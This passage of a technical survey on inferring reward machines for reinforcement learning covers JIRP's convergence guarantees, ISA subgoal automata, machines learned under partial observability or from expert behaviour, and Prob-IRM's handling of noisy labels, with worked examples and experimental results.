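The proof first shows that the revisions must stop. Each new machine fits all the stored traces, while every earlier machine fails on at least one of them, so no machine can come up twice. No hypothesis can have more states than the true machine either, because the true machine always fits the sample and JIRP always picks a smallest one that does. With finitely many labels and reward values, there are only finitely many machines up to that size. (For three states, three labels and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 6^9, or about 10 million, ways to fill in the machine. The table needed seven revisions.)

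If the last machine still gave a wrong reward on some label sequence that can occur, the agent would eventually produce such a sequence and trigger another revision, so that machine would not be the last. The last machine is therefore correct on every sequence that can occur, and Q-learning on the product states then converges to an optimal policy.

The theorem needs each of its conditions:

- Inference must be minimal. A machine could also fit the sample by storing every trace as a separate branch. It would then grow with each counterexample, and the revisions might never stop.
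- Episodes must be long enough for errors to show. If episodes in the building ended after 9 steps, the agent could never complete the 10-step delivery, and the machine that always outputs 0 would fit every trace.
- Exploration must continue. Every available action needs a positive probability at every step, or the agent may never produce the trace that contradicts the hypothesis. Q-learning also has to try every action in every product state infinitely often, which is why the environment must be finite.
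- A finite machine must be able to compute the true reward from the labels, and the labels must be right. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) describes JIRP as assuming perfect knowledge of what holds in the environment. With noisy labels, two episodes can have the same labels and different rewards, and no deterministic machine fits both.

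"Almost surely" means with probability 1. Random exploration could miss some action forever, but the probability of this is zero. "In the limit" means as the number of episodes goes to infinity.

The invented building has 13 positions, so with a three-state machine the formula gives an episode length of 65,535 steps, while the longest trace in the table has only 22. The bound is exponential because the proof has to cover every set of positions where the agent might be, given only the labels. Episodes of that length are sufficient, but much shorter ones will often do. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) derives a comparable "sufficient depth" for inferring a machine from a policy instead of from rewards. That depth also depends on the number of environment states and an upper bound on the number of machine states.

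### Before the limit

The theorem guarantees nothing about the machine or the policy after a given number of episodes. The next counterexample may take arbitrarily long to appear, so a long run of episodes without one doesn't prove that the hypothesis is correct.

A revision isn't guaranteed to improve the policy either. It only has to fit the stored traces, so it can introduce a new error while removing an old one, as the first revision in the table does. In the basic version, the agent also has to relearn all its Q-values from scratch, so performance is likely to drop for a while.

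However, the policy can be optimal long before the machine is correct. After the fifth counterexample in the table, the machine still contains two false successes. In one, the agent breaks the decoration and goes back for a second coffee, which takes 14 steps. In the other, the agent goes to the office first and breaks the decoration on the way to the coffee machine, which takes 13. Both are longer than the real delivery, so the best policy under this faulty machine is already the best policy for the task.

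### Which errors the agent finds

JIRP can correct an error only if the agent produces a trace that reveals it, so which errors it finds depends largely on the agent's policy.

In the machine learned after the fourth counterexample, breaking the decoration has no effect. At the coffee machine, this hypothesis values the short cut over the decoration at 0.729 and the way round at only 0.590, so training pushes the agent over the decoration. The agent then reaches the office and receives no reward, which gives JIRP its next counterexample. The more attractive a false success is, the sooner the agent will usually try it. The two false successes that remain after the fifth counterexample are less attractive than a real delivery, so a trained agent will find them only through random exploration, and they do little harm for the same reason.

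A mistake is harder to discover when it concerns a better route that the agent hasn't found. In the variant of the task that allows either order, going to the office first is one step quicker. Suppose the agent has settled on coffee first, and its hypothesis gives no reward for the other order. To discover the mistake, the agent has to walk 3 steps towards the office against its learned preference. From there its policy would take it on to the coffee machine, where the environment would unexpectedly give it a reward of 1.

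If ε is 0.1 and the agent chooses between two directions when it explores, each step against its preference has a probability of 0.05. The chance of three such steps in a row from the start is 1 in 8,000. If we triple all the distances, the agent needs eight such steps in a row before its policy takes it the rest of the way, and the chance falls to about 1 in 26 billion. The convergence theorem still applies because that chance isn't zero, but nobody will train long enough to see it happen. The odds are much better early in training, before the agent has a strong preference, so the result depends heavily on which route it finds first.

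JIRP is therefore good at catching over-permissive errors, but over-restrictive ones can last much longer. This depends on the environment providing its own reward, which it does not do in setups like RM-VLM.

### Experiments

In their experiments, Xu and colleagues made three changes to the basic algorithm. They collected counterexamples in batches, inferring a new machine at most once every 30 or 100 episodes, and they copied Q-values between equivalent states. They prove that the theorem still holds with both changes. They also replaced the exact search with a faster heuristic, for which the guarantee does not hold. The heuristic builds a tree with a branch for each stored trace, then merges states as long as the result still fits. The final machine fits the sample but may not be as small as possible. Any transition still missing at the end leads to a sink state with a fixed output. If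 that output is 0, an event the agent has never tried in some state looks like a permanent failure.

They tested JIRP in three domains and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Domain | Episode length | JIRP reaches optimal policies | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle obeying right-of-way rules | 100 | Within 100,000 steps | Near zero for up to 2 million steps |
| Office, 9 × 12 grid, four tasks | 1,000 | Within 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps |
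| Minecraft-like world, 21 × 21 grid, four tasks | 400 | Within 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

The vehicle must stop for exactly one time unit at intersections when it is on an ordinary road, and must not stop when it is on a priority road. It learns whether it obeyed the rules only from the reward at the end.

One baseline was Q-learning with an extra bit for each label that records whether the label has occurred. The other was a hierarchical method, in which one controller chooses which label to reach next and neural networks learn how to get there. The first is a weak baseline for some of these tasks. In one, the agent has to go to the office, get coffee, return to the office and then collect the mail. The bits are the same before and after the second office visit, so the agent can't use them to decide when to leave for the mail. JIRP's lead therefore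 comes partly from a kind of memory that this baseline lacks. The comparison also doesn't show how much time the agent loses by inferring the machine instead of starting with the correct one.

For the 108 cells of the office grid, the theorem requires episodes of more than 10^33 steps, but Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000. The good results are evidence that the method works on tasks of this size, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

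JIRP's final machines were sometimes different from what a person would have written. In the vehicle domain, its machine differed from the one Xu and colleagues had drawn, although the two give the same rewards on every label sequence that can occur. For the task of making a plank from wood in a toolshed, JIRP inferred from rewards alone a failure state for using the toolshed before getting wood. The machine that Xu and colleagues show for building a bridge has a separate transition for visiting the workbench or the toolshed, although neither is part of the task.

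### Learning from outcomes instead of rewards

*Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) introduced a similar method, ISA, which learns from how episodes end. As in JIRP, the agent trains with the current automaton until it produces a trace that the automaton misclassifies. A subgoal automaton has accepting and rejecting states but no reward values, and its transitions carry conditions such as "coffee and not office".

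In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) sort traces into goal, dead-end and incomplete ones. This requires the agent to observe from the environment whether an episode has ended and whether it ended in success. The automaton must end every trace in the matching kind of state, which is the same validity test that Parac and colleagues use. A logic-programming system called ILASP searches for the smallest set of transition rules that achieves this. The resulting automaton has the fewest possible states for a given limit on the number of separate transitions from one state to another. In their experiments, agents trained this way earned an average reward comparable to that of agents given a handcrafted automaton.

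Unlike JIRP's machines, these automata distinguish success from failure, but the preference for small solutions leads to the same kind of error. Given only one goal trace, the smallest solution is a single unconditional transition from the initial state to the accepting state. This automaton counts every episode as a success after one step. Incomplete traces rule it out because they show the agent acting for a while without finishing the task.

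Dead-end traces serve the same purpose for failures. If the sample contains none, ISA leaves out the rejecting state to make the search smaller, so the automaton can't include any failure transitions. In the office domain, breaking a decoration ends the episode. The first time this happens, the agent gets a dead-end trace that the automaton fails to reject, and ISA adds the rejecting state. An agent that never breaks a decoration keeps an automaton that ignores decorations. This is harmless while the agent's route avoids them, but the automaton would be wrong on a floor plan where a decoration lies on the shortest path.

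## When the data cannot single out the right machine

In JIRP, further traces can expose a wrong machine because the agent observes its full position and every reward. If either is missing, two different machines may fit everything the learner will ever see. For an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, a machine can predict every reward correctly and still lack the memory the agent needs. An observer who watches an expert but sees no rewards has to work out the machine from the expert's choices alone.

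### Choosing the machine that predicts best

In the three-room cookie environment of *Learning Reward Machines*, the smallest machine that fits the rewards stores no information about the past, so Toro Icarte and colleagues needed another way to choose. They considered choosing the machine whose optimal policy earns the most reward, but that would require computing an optimal policy for every machine they compared. Instead, they chose the machine that best predicts the agent's next observation.

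They call a machine perfect if its state records everything in the past that helps to predict the next step. Formally, for every history that any policy can produce,

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ),

where o is an observation, a an action, r a reward and u the machine state. The pairs of observation and machine state then form an ordinary Markov decision process, so an optimal policy on these pairs is optimal for the whole task. The perfect machine for the cookie building has four states: no cookie, cookie in an unknown room, cookie in the green room and cookie in the blue room.

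Predicting whole observations would be expensive, since they may be images. The search therefore predicts only labels, and only which labels are possible. For each machine state u and label σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that came directly after σ in the traces while the machine was in u. Among machines with at most u_max states, the search looks for the one that minimises

Σ log |N(uₜ, σₜ)|

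over all steps of all traces. Suppose the agent is about to leave the hallway that connects the rooms. Under a one-state machine the next label can be the orange room (which has the button), the blue room with or without a cookie, or the green room with or without one. That is five possibilities, at a cost of log 5, or 1.61. If the perfect machine has recorded that the cookie is in the green room, only three remain (orange, blue without a cookie, green with one), and the cost is log 3, or 1.10.

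Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a perfect machine within the state limit minimises this cost as the number and length of the traces go to infinity. They assume that the policy that collects the traces is exploratory, meaning it gives every action at least some fixed positive probability whatever the agent observes.

The theorem doesn't rule out imperfect machines that also have the lowest cost. In the paper's counterexample, a hidden force pulls the agent downwards and a button switches it off. A perfect machine needs two states, one for each setting of the force. But the button changes only how likely a move is to succeed, and any label that can follow with the force off can also follow with it on. A machine that ignores the button therefore has no higher cost than the perfect one, and the search may return it.

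An agent does not always need a perfect machine. The three-state cookie machine is enough for an optimal policy, even though it predicts less well than the four-state one because it has no state for "the cookie is in the blue room".

### Too few traces, too few states, missing labels

*Learning Reward Machines* also tests the search on two other tasks with the same layout. In the symbol task, a sign shows one of three symbols, sometimes with an arrow, and the agent must go to the matching symbol in the right room. In the 2-keys task, the agent must open two locked doors but can carry only one key at a time, and the keys start in random places. The table gives the lowest average cost that any of four search methods found for random traces of two sizes.

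| Task | 1,000 steps, up to 5 states | 1,000 steps, up to 10 states | 1 million steps, up to 5 states | 1 million steps, up to 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie | 12.6 | 6.5 | 26,463 | 26,462 |
| Symbol | 21.0 | 16.2 | 29,688 | 27,050 |
| 2-keys | 6.9 | 3.5 | 24,397 | 23,353 |

Four states are enough for the cookie building. With a million steps of data, a higher limit on states barely changes the objective that the learner minimizes, but with a thousand steps, the higher limit halves that objective. The extra states must be fitting chance patterns in the sample, because the agent has visited each one so few times that only one or two labels have ever followed, and the machine treats all others as impossible.

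A good score on the search objective is therefore weak evidence that a machine is right. In *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues compared the machines their search found with handcrafted perfect ones on the same traces. Most of the learned machines scored at least as well as the perfect one. They point out that the search had thus either found a perfect machine or exposed gaps in the training traces.

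The agent can correct errors of this kind with new experience. Whenever it sees a label that isn't in N(u, σ), it adds the trace to its data and searches again. It adopts the new machine only if that machine has a lower objective value, and then relearns its policy from scratch.

Too low a state limit is harder to notice. The symbol task has nine possible instructions (three symbols, each with a left arrow, a right arrow or no arrow), and the perfect machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues drew for the 2-keys task has seven states. With a million steps, a limit of five raises the cost by about 10% on the symbol task and 4% on the 2-keys task. The search still returns a machine, but it merges situations that differ. Its prediction sets are therefore large, and after enough traces they contain everything that can happen. The check on N(u, σ) only catches machines that rule out too much, so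 this one is unlikely to trigger a new search.

Raising the limit doesn't help if the labels omit a needed event. For example, if no label records picking up the key to a locked room, every machine built from the remaining labels is in the same state just before and just after the pickup. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs about the hidden state, but their proof uses a separate proposition for every pair of action and observation, far more detail than a practical set of labels contains.

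The search can also fail to find the best machine in its range. On the 2-keys task with a million steps and ten states, an exact solver stopped after ten minutes with an average objective value of 38,087 (lower is better). A simple local search, which changes one transition at a time and restarts when it gets stuck, averaged 23,353.

### What the agents achieved

In experiments with learning agents, Toro Icarte and colleagues allowed each reward machine up to ten states and collected 200,000 random steps before the first search. Over 30 runs with the local search, the median agent reached an optimal policy in the cookie building and a near-optimal one on the symbol task. Four deep reinforcement learning baselines made little progress on any task, even in their best runs, which are the ones plotted. Three baselines used recurrent networks as memory, and the fourth received the last ten observations.

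The agents used one of two learning algorithms. One treats the machine state as an extra input. The other also shares experience between machine states. It learned faster and found considerably better policies on the 2-keys task, but it was less stable when the machines came from a weaker search. Toro Icarte and colleagues suspect that a poor machine hurts this algorithm more because it relies more on the machine's structure.

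### A second machine for transitions

*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* makes small machines safe again by taking a different approach. In its example of the key, the toilet and the sofa, the smallest reward machine has two states, one for before the toilet and one for after. It leaves out the key, which affects where the agent can go, because the reward depends only on the toilet and the sofa.

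The proposed solution is to infer a second automaton, called a transition machine. It reads the same labels, but its output function takes its own state q, the current observation and the action, and returns the next observation. In the example it needs two states, one for before the key and one for after. The agent then chooses its actions based on the triple (o, u, q), which contains both facts. Each automaton can be as small as its data allow, because together they must predict the observations as well as the rewards.

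Like JIRP's faster heuristic, the inference algorithm merges states in a tree of traces. It finds the smallest correct automata if the traces cover every state and transition and contain evidence against every wrong merge. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and nobody can check it in advance because it refers to the true automata.

The algorithm infers the transition machine first and adds its state to each observation before it infers the reward machine. Suppose entering the locked room earns a reward. Going up from the corridor then earns the reward only with the key, so the reward seems to depend on history even though only the door does. In a random 25 × 25 grid, the full method inferred a reward machine with 2 states. Without the added transition state, the reward machine had 15 states when inferred from 10,000 traces and 218 when inferred from 1,000.

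The algorithm was also much faster than two earlier methods, one based on hidden Markov models and the other on integer programming:

| Grid | New algorithm | Hidden Markov model | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.3 s | 104.0 s | 5.3 s |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 s | Over 6,000 s | About 5,500 s |
| 5 × 5 | 56.1 s | Timed out | Timed out |

These figures measure speed, so they don't show which method makes fewer errors on scarce data. The comparison also leaves out the local search of Toro Icarte and colleagues because its running time depends on its settings.

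In the 25 × 25 grid, a Q-learning agent using the inferred automata converged to the optimal policy, even though the inferred reward machine had two states and the one that generated the environment had three. Perhaps the seven-state transition machine already supplied the missing distinction. The method works only in deterministic environments, so it cannot handle the cookie building, where the cookie's location is random.

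### Learning from behaviour without rewards

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) study an observer who sees an expert's positions and labels but not its rewards or machine state. They assume the expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such an expert tries every action sometimes and better actions more often, so its behaviour also reveals how it ranks the inferior ones.

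If the expert stands in the same place after two different label histories and acts differently, the two histories must lead to different machine states. Identical actions don't show that the states are the same, because the expert may act identically in two different states. A SAT solver looks for the smallest machine that separates every pair of histories with different behaviour. A second step then finds rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal.

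The data can identify the true machine only up to policy equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies assign the same action probabilities after every history that can occur there. Machines that give the same rewards on all of those histories are policy-equivalent, and so are machines that give different rewards but lead to the same optimal behaviour.

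Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to |S| · u_max² steps, where |S| is the number of environment states, are enough to expose any error in a candidate machine that longer histories would expose. When the true machine and the candidate run side by side, their states and the expert's position can form at most |S| · u_max² combinations, so any longer history visits some combination twice. Removing the steps between the two visits leaves the final combination unchanged, so if two long histories expose an error in the candidate, two shorter ones do too. For the 13 positions of the delivery building and three machine states, the bound is 117 steps.

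Much shorter histories were enough in their examples. In a 4 × 4 grid where the expert patrols four rooms in order, the bound for four machine states is 256, but a depth of 6 left only the true machine and copies of it with the states renamed. They used a depth of 9 when they added hallways between the rooms, because the expert then passes through more labels before it reaches the later machine states.

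The method assumes the observer knows the expert's exact action probabilities after every history up to the chosen depth. Real demonstrations give only estimates, and two estimates will usually differ slightly even when the true probabilities are equal. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, includes tests on a robotic arm and on data from experiments with mice.

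Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, remove the labels as well, so the solver must infer both the automaton and the labelling function from positions alone. The same depth bound holds, but short histories leave far more candidates. In a warehouse task where the robot must pick up a load, drop it off and avoid a danger zone, over 150,000 candidates fit the data at depth 3. At depth 9 only 12 remained, all renamings of the true solution.

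The full set of histories becomes unmanageable at such depths. On the patrol task, it produced 414 million pairs with different behaviour at depth 9, or about 25 GB of data. Shehab and colleagues therefore ask only about selected pairs of histories, which about half of the candidates send to the same machine state and the other half send to different ones. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the candidates that send both to the same state are wrong. With the larger of two sample sizes, 96.6% of 30 trials reached the true solution by depth 13. Random questions still left 378 candidates on average. The method requires the observer to find out what the expert would do after a chosen history, which a fixed set of recordings may not show.

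### Which ambiguities change the policy

Renaming the machine states doesn't change what the agent does, and neither does renaming the labels in the original environment. But the labelling function that the 2026 method learns only lists which positions belong together, without identifying what they have in common, so somebody would have to label the positions again in a new building.

Merging a success with a failure can also be harmless for training. In one example from Shehab and colleagues, a robot must stack blocks in arrangement a and then b without passing through d. Success gives a reward of 1 on every later step, while passing through d gives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either ending, the robot's actions do not affect its reward, so the expert acts at random, and the smallest machine that fits its behaviour merges the two endings. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward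 of 1 on every step adds up to 10. A machine that gives 10 for reaching b, 0.2 for reaching d and nothing afterwards therefore ranks all policies correctly. However, it is useless for checking whether the robot succeeded, because both endings lead to the same machine state.

Other ambiguities become harmful when the environment changes. Take an invented office with a single corridor. From the start it is 2 steps to the mail room, 2 more to the coffee machine and 3 more to the office. The expert walks to the office and earns 1 there. Two machines explain this:

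- Machine A requires coffee, then the office.
- Machine B requires mail, then coffee, then the office.

Nobody can get to the coffee machine without passing through the mail room, so A and B give the same rewards on every history possible in this corridor. No demonstration, however long, can distinguish them, even if the learner also sees the rewards.

Now someone opens a door that puts the coffee machine 1 step from the start. An agent trained on A goes through the door, while one trained on B still goes to the mail room first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the results are:

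| True task | Machine used for training | Steps | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 4 | 0.729 |
| A | B | 7 | 0.531 |
| B | A | 4 | 0 |
| B | B | 7 | 0.531 |

A search for the smallest machine picks A, which has one state fewer. If mail was part of the task, an agent trained with A fails it, whereas wrongly choosing B would only have made the agent slower. If the environment provided its own reward, the first delivery without mail would reveal the error. When the inferred machine supplies the only reward, the agent receives 1 for that delivery and training continues with the error undetected.

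## Machines learned from noisy labels and noisy rewards

JIRP and ISA require a machine to fit every stored trace exactly, which makes sense only if the traces are correct. Suppose the agent in the delivery building brings the coffee to the office on step 10, but its sensor misses the office. The trace then has {coffee} on step 4, blank labels on all other steps and a reward of 1 on step 10. In another episode, the agent picks up the coffee on step 4 and spends the next six steps in the corridors. This trace has the same labels but a reward of 0 on step 10, so no reward machine can fit both traces.

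If the agent in the second episode had reached the coffee on step 6 instead, a machine could fit both traces by counting blank labels. The machine would need extra states for counting that have nothing to do with the task, and the next sensor error might require more.

### Learning the labels along with the machine

Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, give an example in which the errors are in the agent's map. The office has two rows of five cells, and the agent earns 1 for bringing coffee to the office without entering a cell with an obstacle. Its estimate of the labels is wrong in four cells:

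| Cell | True label | Estimated label |
|---|---|---|
| Top row, second | {coffee} | {coffee, obstacle} |
| Top row, fourth | {} | {office} |
| Bottom row, second | {obstacle} | {coffee} |
| Bottom row, third | {obstacle} | {office, obstacle} |
| Bottom row, fourth | {office} | {office} |

The agent walks along the top row to the fourth cell and then down to the office, where it earns 1. On the estimated labels, the correct reward machine moves to its failure state at the coffee machine and outputs 0 from then on. Replacing the reward machine doesn't help, because the labels no longer distinguish the office from other cells. For instance, if walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is, an agent that bumps into the wall above the fourth cell reads {office} twice, just like the agent that goes down to the office, but it earns nothing.

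An algorithm like JIRP will then search through larger and larger machines for one that doesn't exist. Verginis and colleagues suggest limiting the number of states and falling back on the last valid machine. This requires an upper bound on the size of the true machine, and a loose bound can make the search very slow.

Their main remedy is to correct the labels. The agent keeps a probability for every event in every cell and updates it with Bayes' rule after each observation. If a sensor fires 90% of the time when an event holds and 10% of the time when it doesn't, one detection raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.99. Their algorithm, an extension of JIRP, treats every event with a probability of at least 0.5 as true.

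The algorithm keeps two copies of these probabilities because changing the labels after every observation would make the stored traces inconsistent with each other. It updates one copy constantly and labels traces with the other, which stays fixed until the two differ by more than a set threshold. The algorithm then copies the new probabilities over and restarts learning, discarding the machine, the Q-values and all stored counterexamples.

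Verginis and colleagues prove that this procedure infers a machine equivalent to the true one in the limit and learns a policy that accomplishes the task. The proof assumes that episodes are long enough and that the estimated labels eventually become and stay more likely right than wrong. In their experiments, the algorithm converged better than a version that never updated its probabilities. But it relies on repeated observations of the same place, which are hard to get when positions are continuous or the relevant objects move.

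### Prob-IRM: letting the machine ignore some traces

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) extends ISA with Prob-IRM, which doesn't require the reward machine to fit every trace. The journal version (Parać and colleagues, October 2026) trains neural-network policies and also handles continuous environments.

Prob-IRM starts with the probability of each event given the sensor readings. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. On a map with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines, a detection is correct only 65% of the time, because the other 106 cells can all produce false alarms.

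The agent then can't be sure which state the machine is in, so it keeps a belief over machine states, b. After each step, the new belief in a state u' is

b'(u') = Σ P(L) · b(u),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state u and a label L for which δᵤ(u, L) = u'. After the coffee sensor fires for the first time, b is about 0.65 for u₁ and 0.35 for u₀. The policy receives b as an input along with the environment state.

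The training reward also comes from the machine. It equals any increase in the agent's belief that the machine is in the accepting state, minus any increase in its belief that the machine is in the rejecting state. A shaping reward computed from the same belief speeds up training. The environment reveals only whether an episode has ended and whether it ended in success. Prob-IRM assumes that the agent observes both without error, so the machine can still be checked against them even when every label is doubtful.

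To learn a machine, Prob-IRM turns its uncertain traces into examples for ILASP, the logic-programming system that ISA uses:

1. It samples ten ordinary traces from each noisy one. If coffee had a probability of 0.65 at some step, about 65% of the samples contain coffee there.
2. It removes blank labels and consecutive repeats, so a machine can't fit errors by counting blanks. It also adds the beginnings of goal and dead-end traces as examples of incomplete ones.
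3. It gives each distinct trace a penalty, which ILASP has to pay if the machine misclassifies that trace. The penalty grows with the number of times the trace was sampled and shrinks with the number of examples of the same kind (goal, dead-end or incomplete). Otherwise the many failures of an untrained agent would swamp its few successes.
4. ILASP looks for the machine with the lowest score, which is the length of its rules plus the penalties for all the traces it gets wrong.

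A trace that results from a rare sensor error carries a small penalty, so misclassifying it adds less to the total penalty than adding rules for it would. The same applies to rare traces that are correct. Parac and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that succeeds by reaching either A or B. The trace penalties add up to 10, and each transition in the machine carries a penalty of 6. After one success at A and one at B, each trace carries a penalty of 5. If the machine already accepts A, adding a transition for B adds a penalty of 6 and ignoring B adds 5, so the machine continues to reject the success at B.

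It can also switch back and forth. After another success at B, the penalties are about 3 for A and 7 for B, and ILASP now selects a machine that accepts only B. More successes at A can reverse this. ISA provably converges because its examples are all binding, but Prob-IRM has no such guarantee. Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice, since each switch needs more new traces than the last. In their example, the hundredth machine requires about 500 million traces.

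Prob-IRM also doesn't search for the smallest machine. JIRP and ISA add a state whenever no machine of the current size fits the traces. Prob-IRM allows a machine to ignore traces, so some machine always fits and this rule would never add a state. Prob-IRM therefore lets ILASP use up to ten states from the start.

### When to learn a new machine

With noisy labels, a single mismatch between the machine and an episode's outcome might only be a sensor error, so Prob-IRM measures the mismatch over many episodes. At the end of each episode, it records an error of −log p, where p is the probability that the belief assigns to the actual outcome. If the agent succeeded, the error is 0.11 when its belief in the accepting state is 0.9, and 2.3 when that belief is 0.1.

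Prob-IRM learns a new machine when the average error since the last revision exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a p of about 0.55. It waits for a minimum number of episodes after each revision and adopts the new machine only if it scores better than the old one. A revision restarts policy training from scratch.

Parac and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 2 and found that the choice made little difference, which they attribute mainly to the comparison of scores. A threshold of 0 only makes ILASP run more often.

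### Results against handwritten machines and recurrent networks

The experiments cover three tasks in the office grid and three in WaterWorld, where a ball-like agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a certain order. For each office task, the agents trained on five sets of ten random maps. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the coffee and mail task, where both sensors were. A detection was right with probability 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8.

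Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with ISA, with agents that had a correct handwritten machine, and with a recurrent network that had to learn to remember past labels.

| Task | Prob-IRM | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Matches the handwritten machine but takes longer | Never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail in any order, then office | Comparable to the handwritten machine | Fails |
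| Visit A, B, C and D in order | Succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Fails |
| Red, green, blue in order | Close to the handwritten machine | Much slower |
| Red before green, blue at any time | Matches the handwritten machine, including in speed | Slower, but succeeds |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | Succeeds at all noise levels | No progress |

ISA did well on the first five tasks without noise but much worse with noise. On the last task it failed even without noise because ILASP timed out. Parac and colleagues attribute this to their own set-up, which added all conflicting traces at once instead of one at a time.

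These noise levels are milder than they look. On a map with so few special cells, a sensor must be right more than 99% of the time for even 80% of its detections to be correct, so it rarely misses an event and most of its errors are false alarms.

A harder test replaced the simulated sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers made errors of both kinds, and the decoration detector was especially poor, averaging an F1 score of 0.59 (1 is perfect). Both agents learned suboptimal policies, and Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the agent using the handwritten machine.

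Longer tasks are a more serious problem. At a confidence of 0.8, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, began to struggle at four and did very badly at five. The chance of an error-free goal trace falls exponentially with the length of the task. If each of five events appears in a sampled trace with probability 0.8, about a third of the samples contain all five.

The search for machines also becomes time-consuming. For the four-place task at 0.8, ILASP took an average of 27% of the total training time, and 75% in the worst run.

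### Why an imperfect machine can be good enough

Parać and colleagues reported in 2024 that agents can succeed even when the machines Prob-IRM learns for them are imperfect. This fits the earlier result for the delivery task, where an error matters only if it makes a worse behaviour look best or removes memory the agent needs. Prob-IRM tends to ignore rare traces, and a trained agent may never need the behaviour those traces represent.

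An error may also concern traces that the environment can't produce. Suppose the agent can get to the office only after visiting the coffee machine. Parac and colleagues point out that Prob-IRM, like JIRP and ISA, would then learn a reward machine that tracks reaching the office but not getting the coffee. This does no harm if the coffee machine stands in the only corridor to the office, because the agent collects the coffee anyway. But if visiting the coffee machine unlocks a door, the agent may need to remember whether it has been there, and the learned reward machine doesn't record that.

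With noisy labels, a learned machine can do better than the correct one. In one experiment on the coffee task, where the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, Prob-IRM outperformed the handwritten machine. Under the handwritten machine, a little belief moves from the initial state towards the accepting state at every step, because the agent might have come across coffee and the office without a clear detection. The episode ends once the combined belief in the accepting and rejecting states reaches 0.5, whether or not the agent has delivered anything. If just 0.2% of the remaining belief moved at each step, the combined belief would reach 0.5 after about 350 steps, and episodes can last 500. The learned machine slows this drift, so fewer episodes end too early.

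The belief can also grow without new evidence, because the update treats each reading as independent even if the agent hasn't moved. In the 99% sensor example, standing at the coffee machine for two more steps, with the same reading each time, raises the belief in u₁ from 0.65 to 0.96. Since the training reward depends on the belief, an agent could in principle earn reward by standing still in a cell that looks like the office, much as the mining agents in earlier experiments dug repeatedly in the same square. Parac and colleagues report little practical effect in their tasks.

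A simpler alternative to a belief is to treat every event above a fixed probability as true. At a confidence of 0.8, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every detection, so Prob-IRM couldn't learn a machine.

Some imperfect machines do fail. When Parac and colleagues cut the total penalty for the coffee-and-mail task from the default of 3,200 to 100 or 200, keeping the rules short counted for more than fitting the traces, and the resulting machines didn't solve the task reliably.

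### What an exploiting policy stops collecting

The agent that collects traces for the next reward machine is trained with the current one. Once it has a good policy, it takes nearly the same route every time. Parac and colleagues warn that the agent may then succeed along only one path and produce very few of the incomplete and dead-end traces that ILASP needs to learn intermediate states and alternative paths.

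This bias affects JIRP too, because an agent that has settled on one order of subgoals rarely tries the other. But once JIRP has stored a counterexample, every later machine must fit it, however rare it is. In Prob-IRM, an old trace loses weight as new traces of the same kind accumulate. Suppose goal, dead-end and incomplete traces each account for a third of the total penalty of 3,200. Prob-IRM then discards a success that makes up less than about 0.2% of the goal traces, because its penalty is below 2. The next machine may therefore omit a path that the previous one had right.

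As a remedy, Prob-IRM generates examples from the machine it already has. It lists every path from the initial state to the accepting or rejecting state, and every shorter sequence made by leaving out steps. For each sequence, it constructs the simplest labels that satisfy the conditions on the transitions, then runs the machine on them to classify them as a goal, dead-end or incomplete trace. A path with three transitions produces seven examples. One of them might show that C followed by D, without A and B, is not a success.

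Generated examples count a quarter as much as sampled ones. On the four-colour task at a confidence of 0.8, they made training converge substantially faster.

However, this method preserves the machine's mistakes as well as what it learned correctly. If the machine wrongly accepts reaching the office without coffee, Prob-IRM will generate that trace as a goal trace, which counts in favour of keeping the error. The generated examples also cannot include paths missing from the machine, so the agent still has to find new routes by exploration.

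### Noisy rewards

Prob-IRM assumes fixed rewards of 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, deals with exact labels and noisy rewards. In its main example, an agent finds equipment, mines gold or platinum and sells it at a market where prices fluctuate, so the same labels can lead to a reward of 0.95 in one episode and 1 in the next. JIRP treats this as a contradiction, or adds states to explain the difference.

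A stochastic reward machine has ordinary transitions, but each one outputs a probability distribution instead of a number. Corazza and colleagues prove that two such machines lead to the same optimal policy if their outputs have the same averages on every sequence of labels. The learner therefore only needs to find the right structure and averages.

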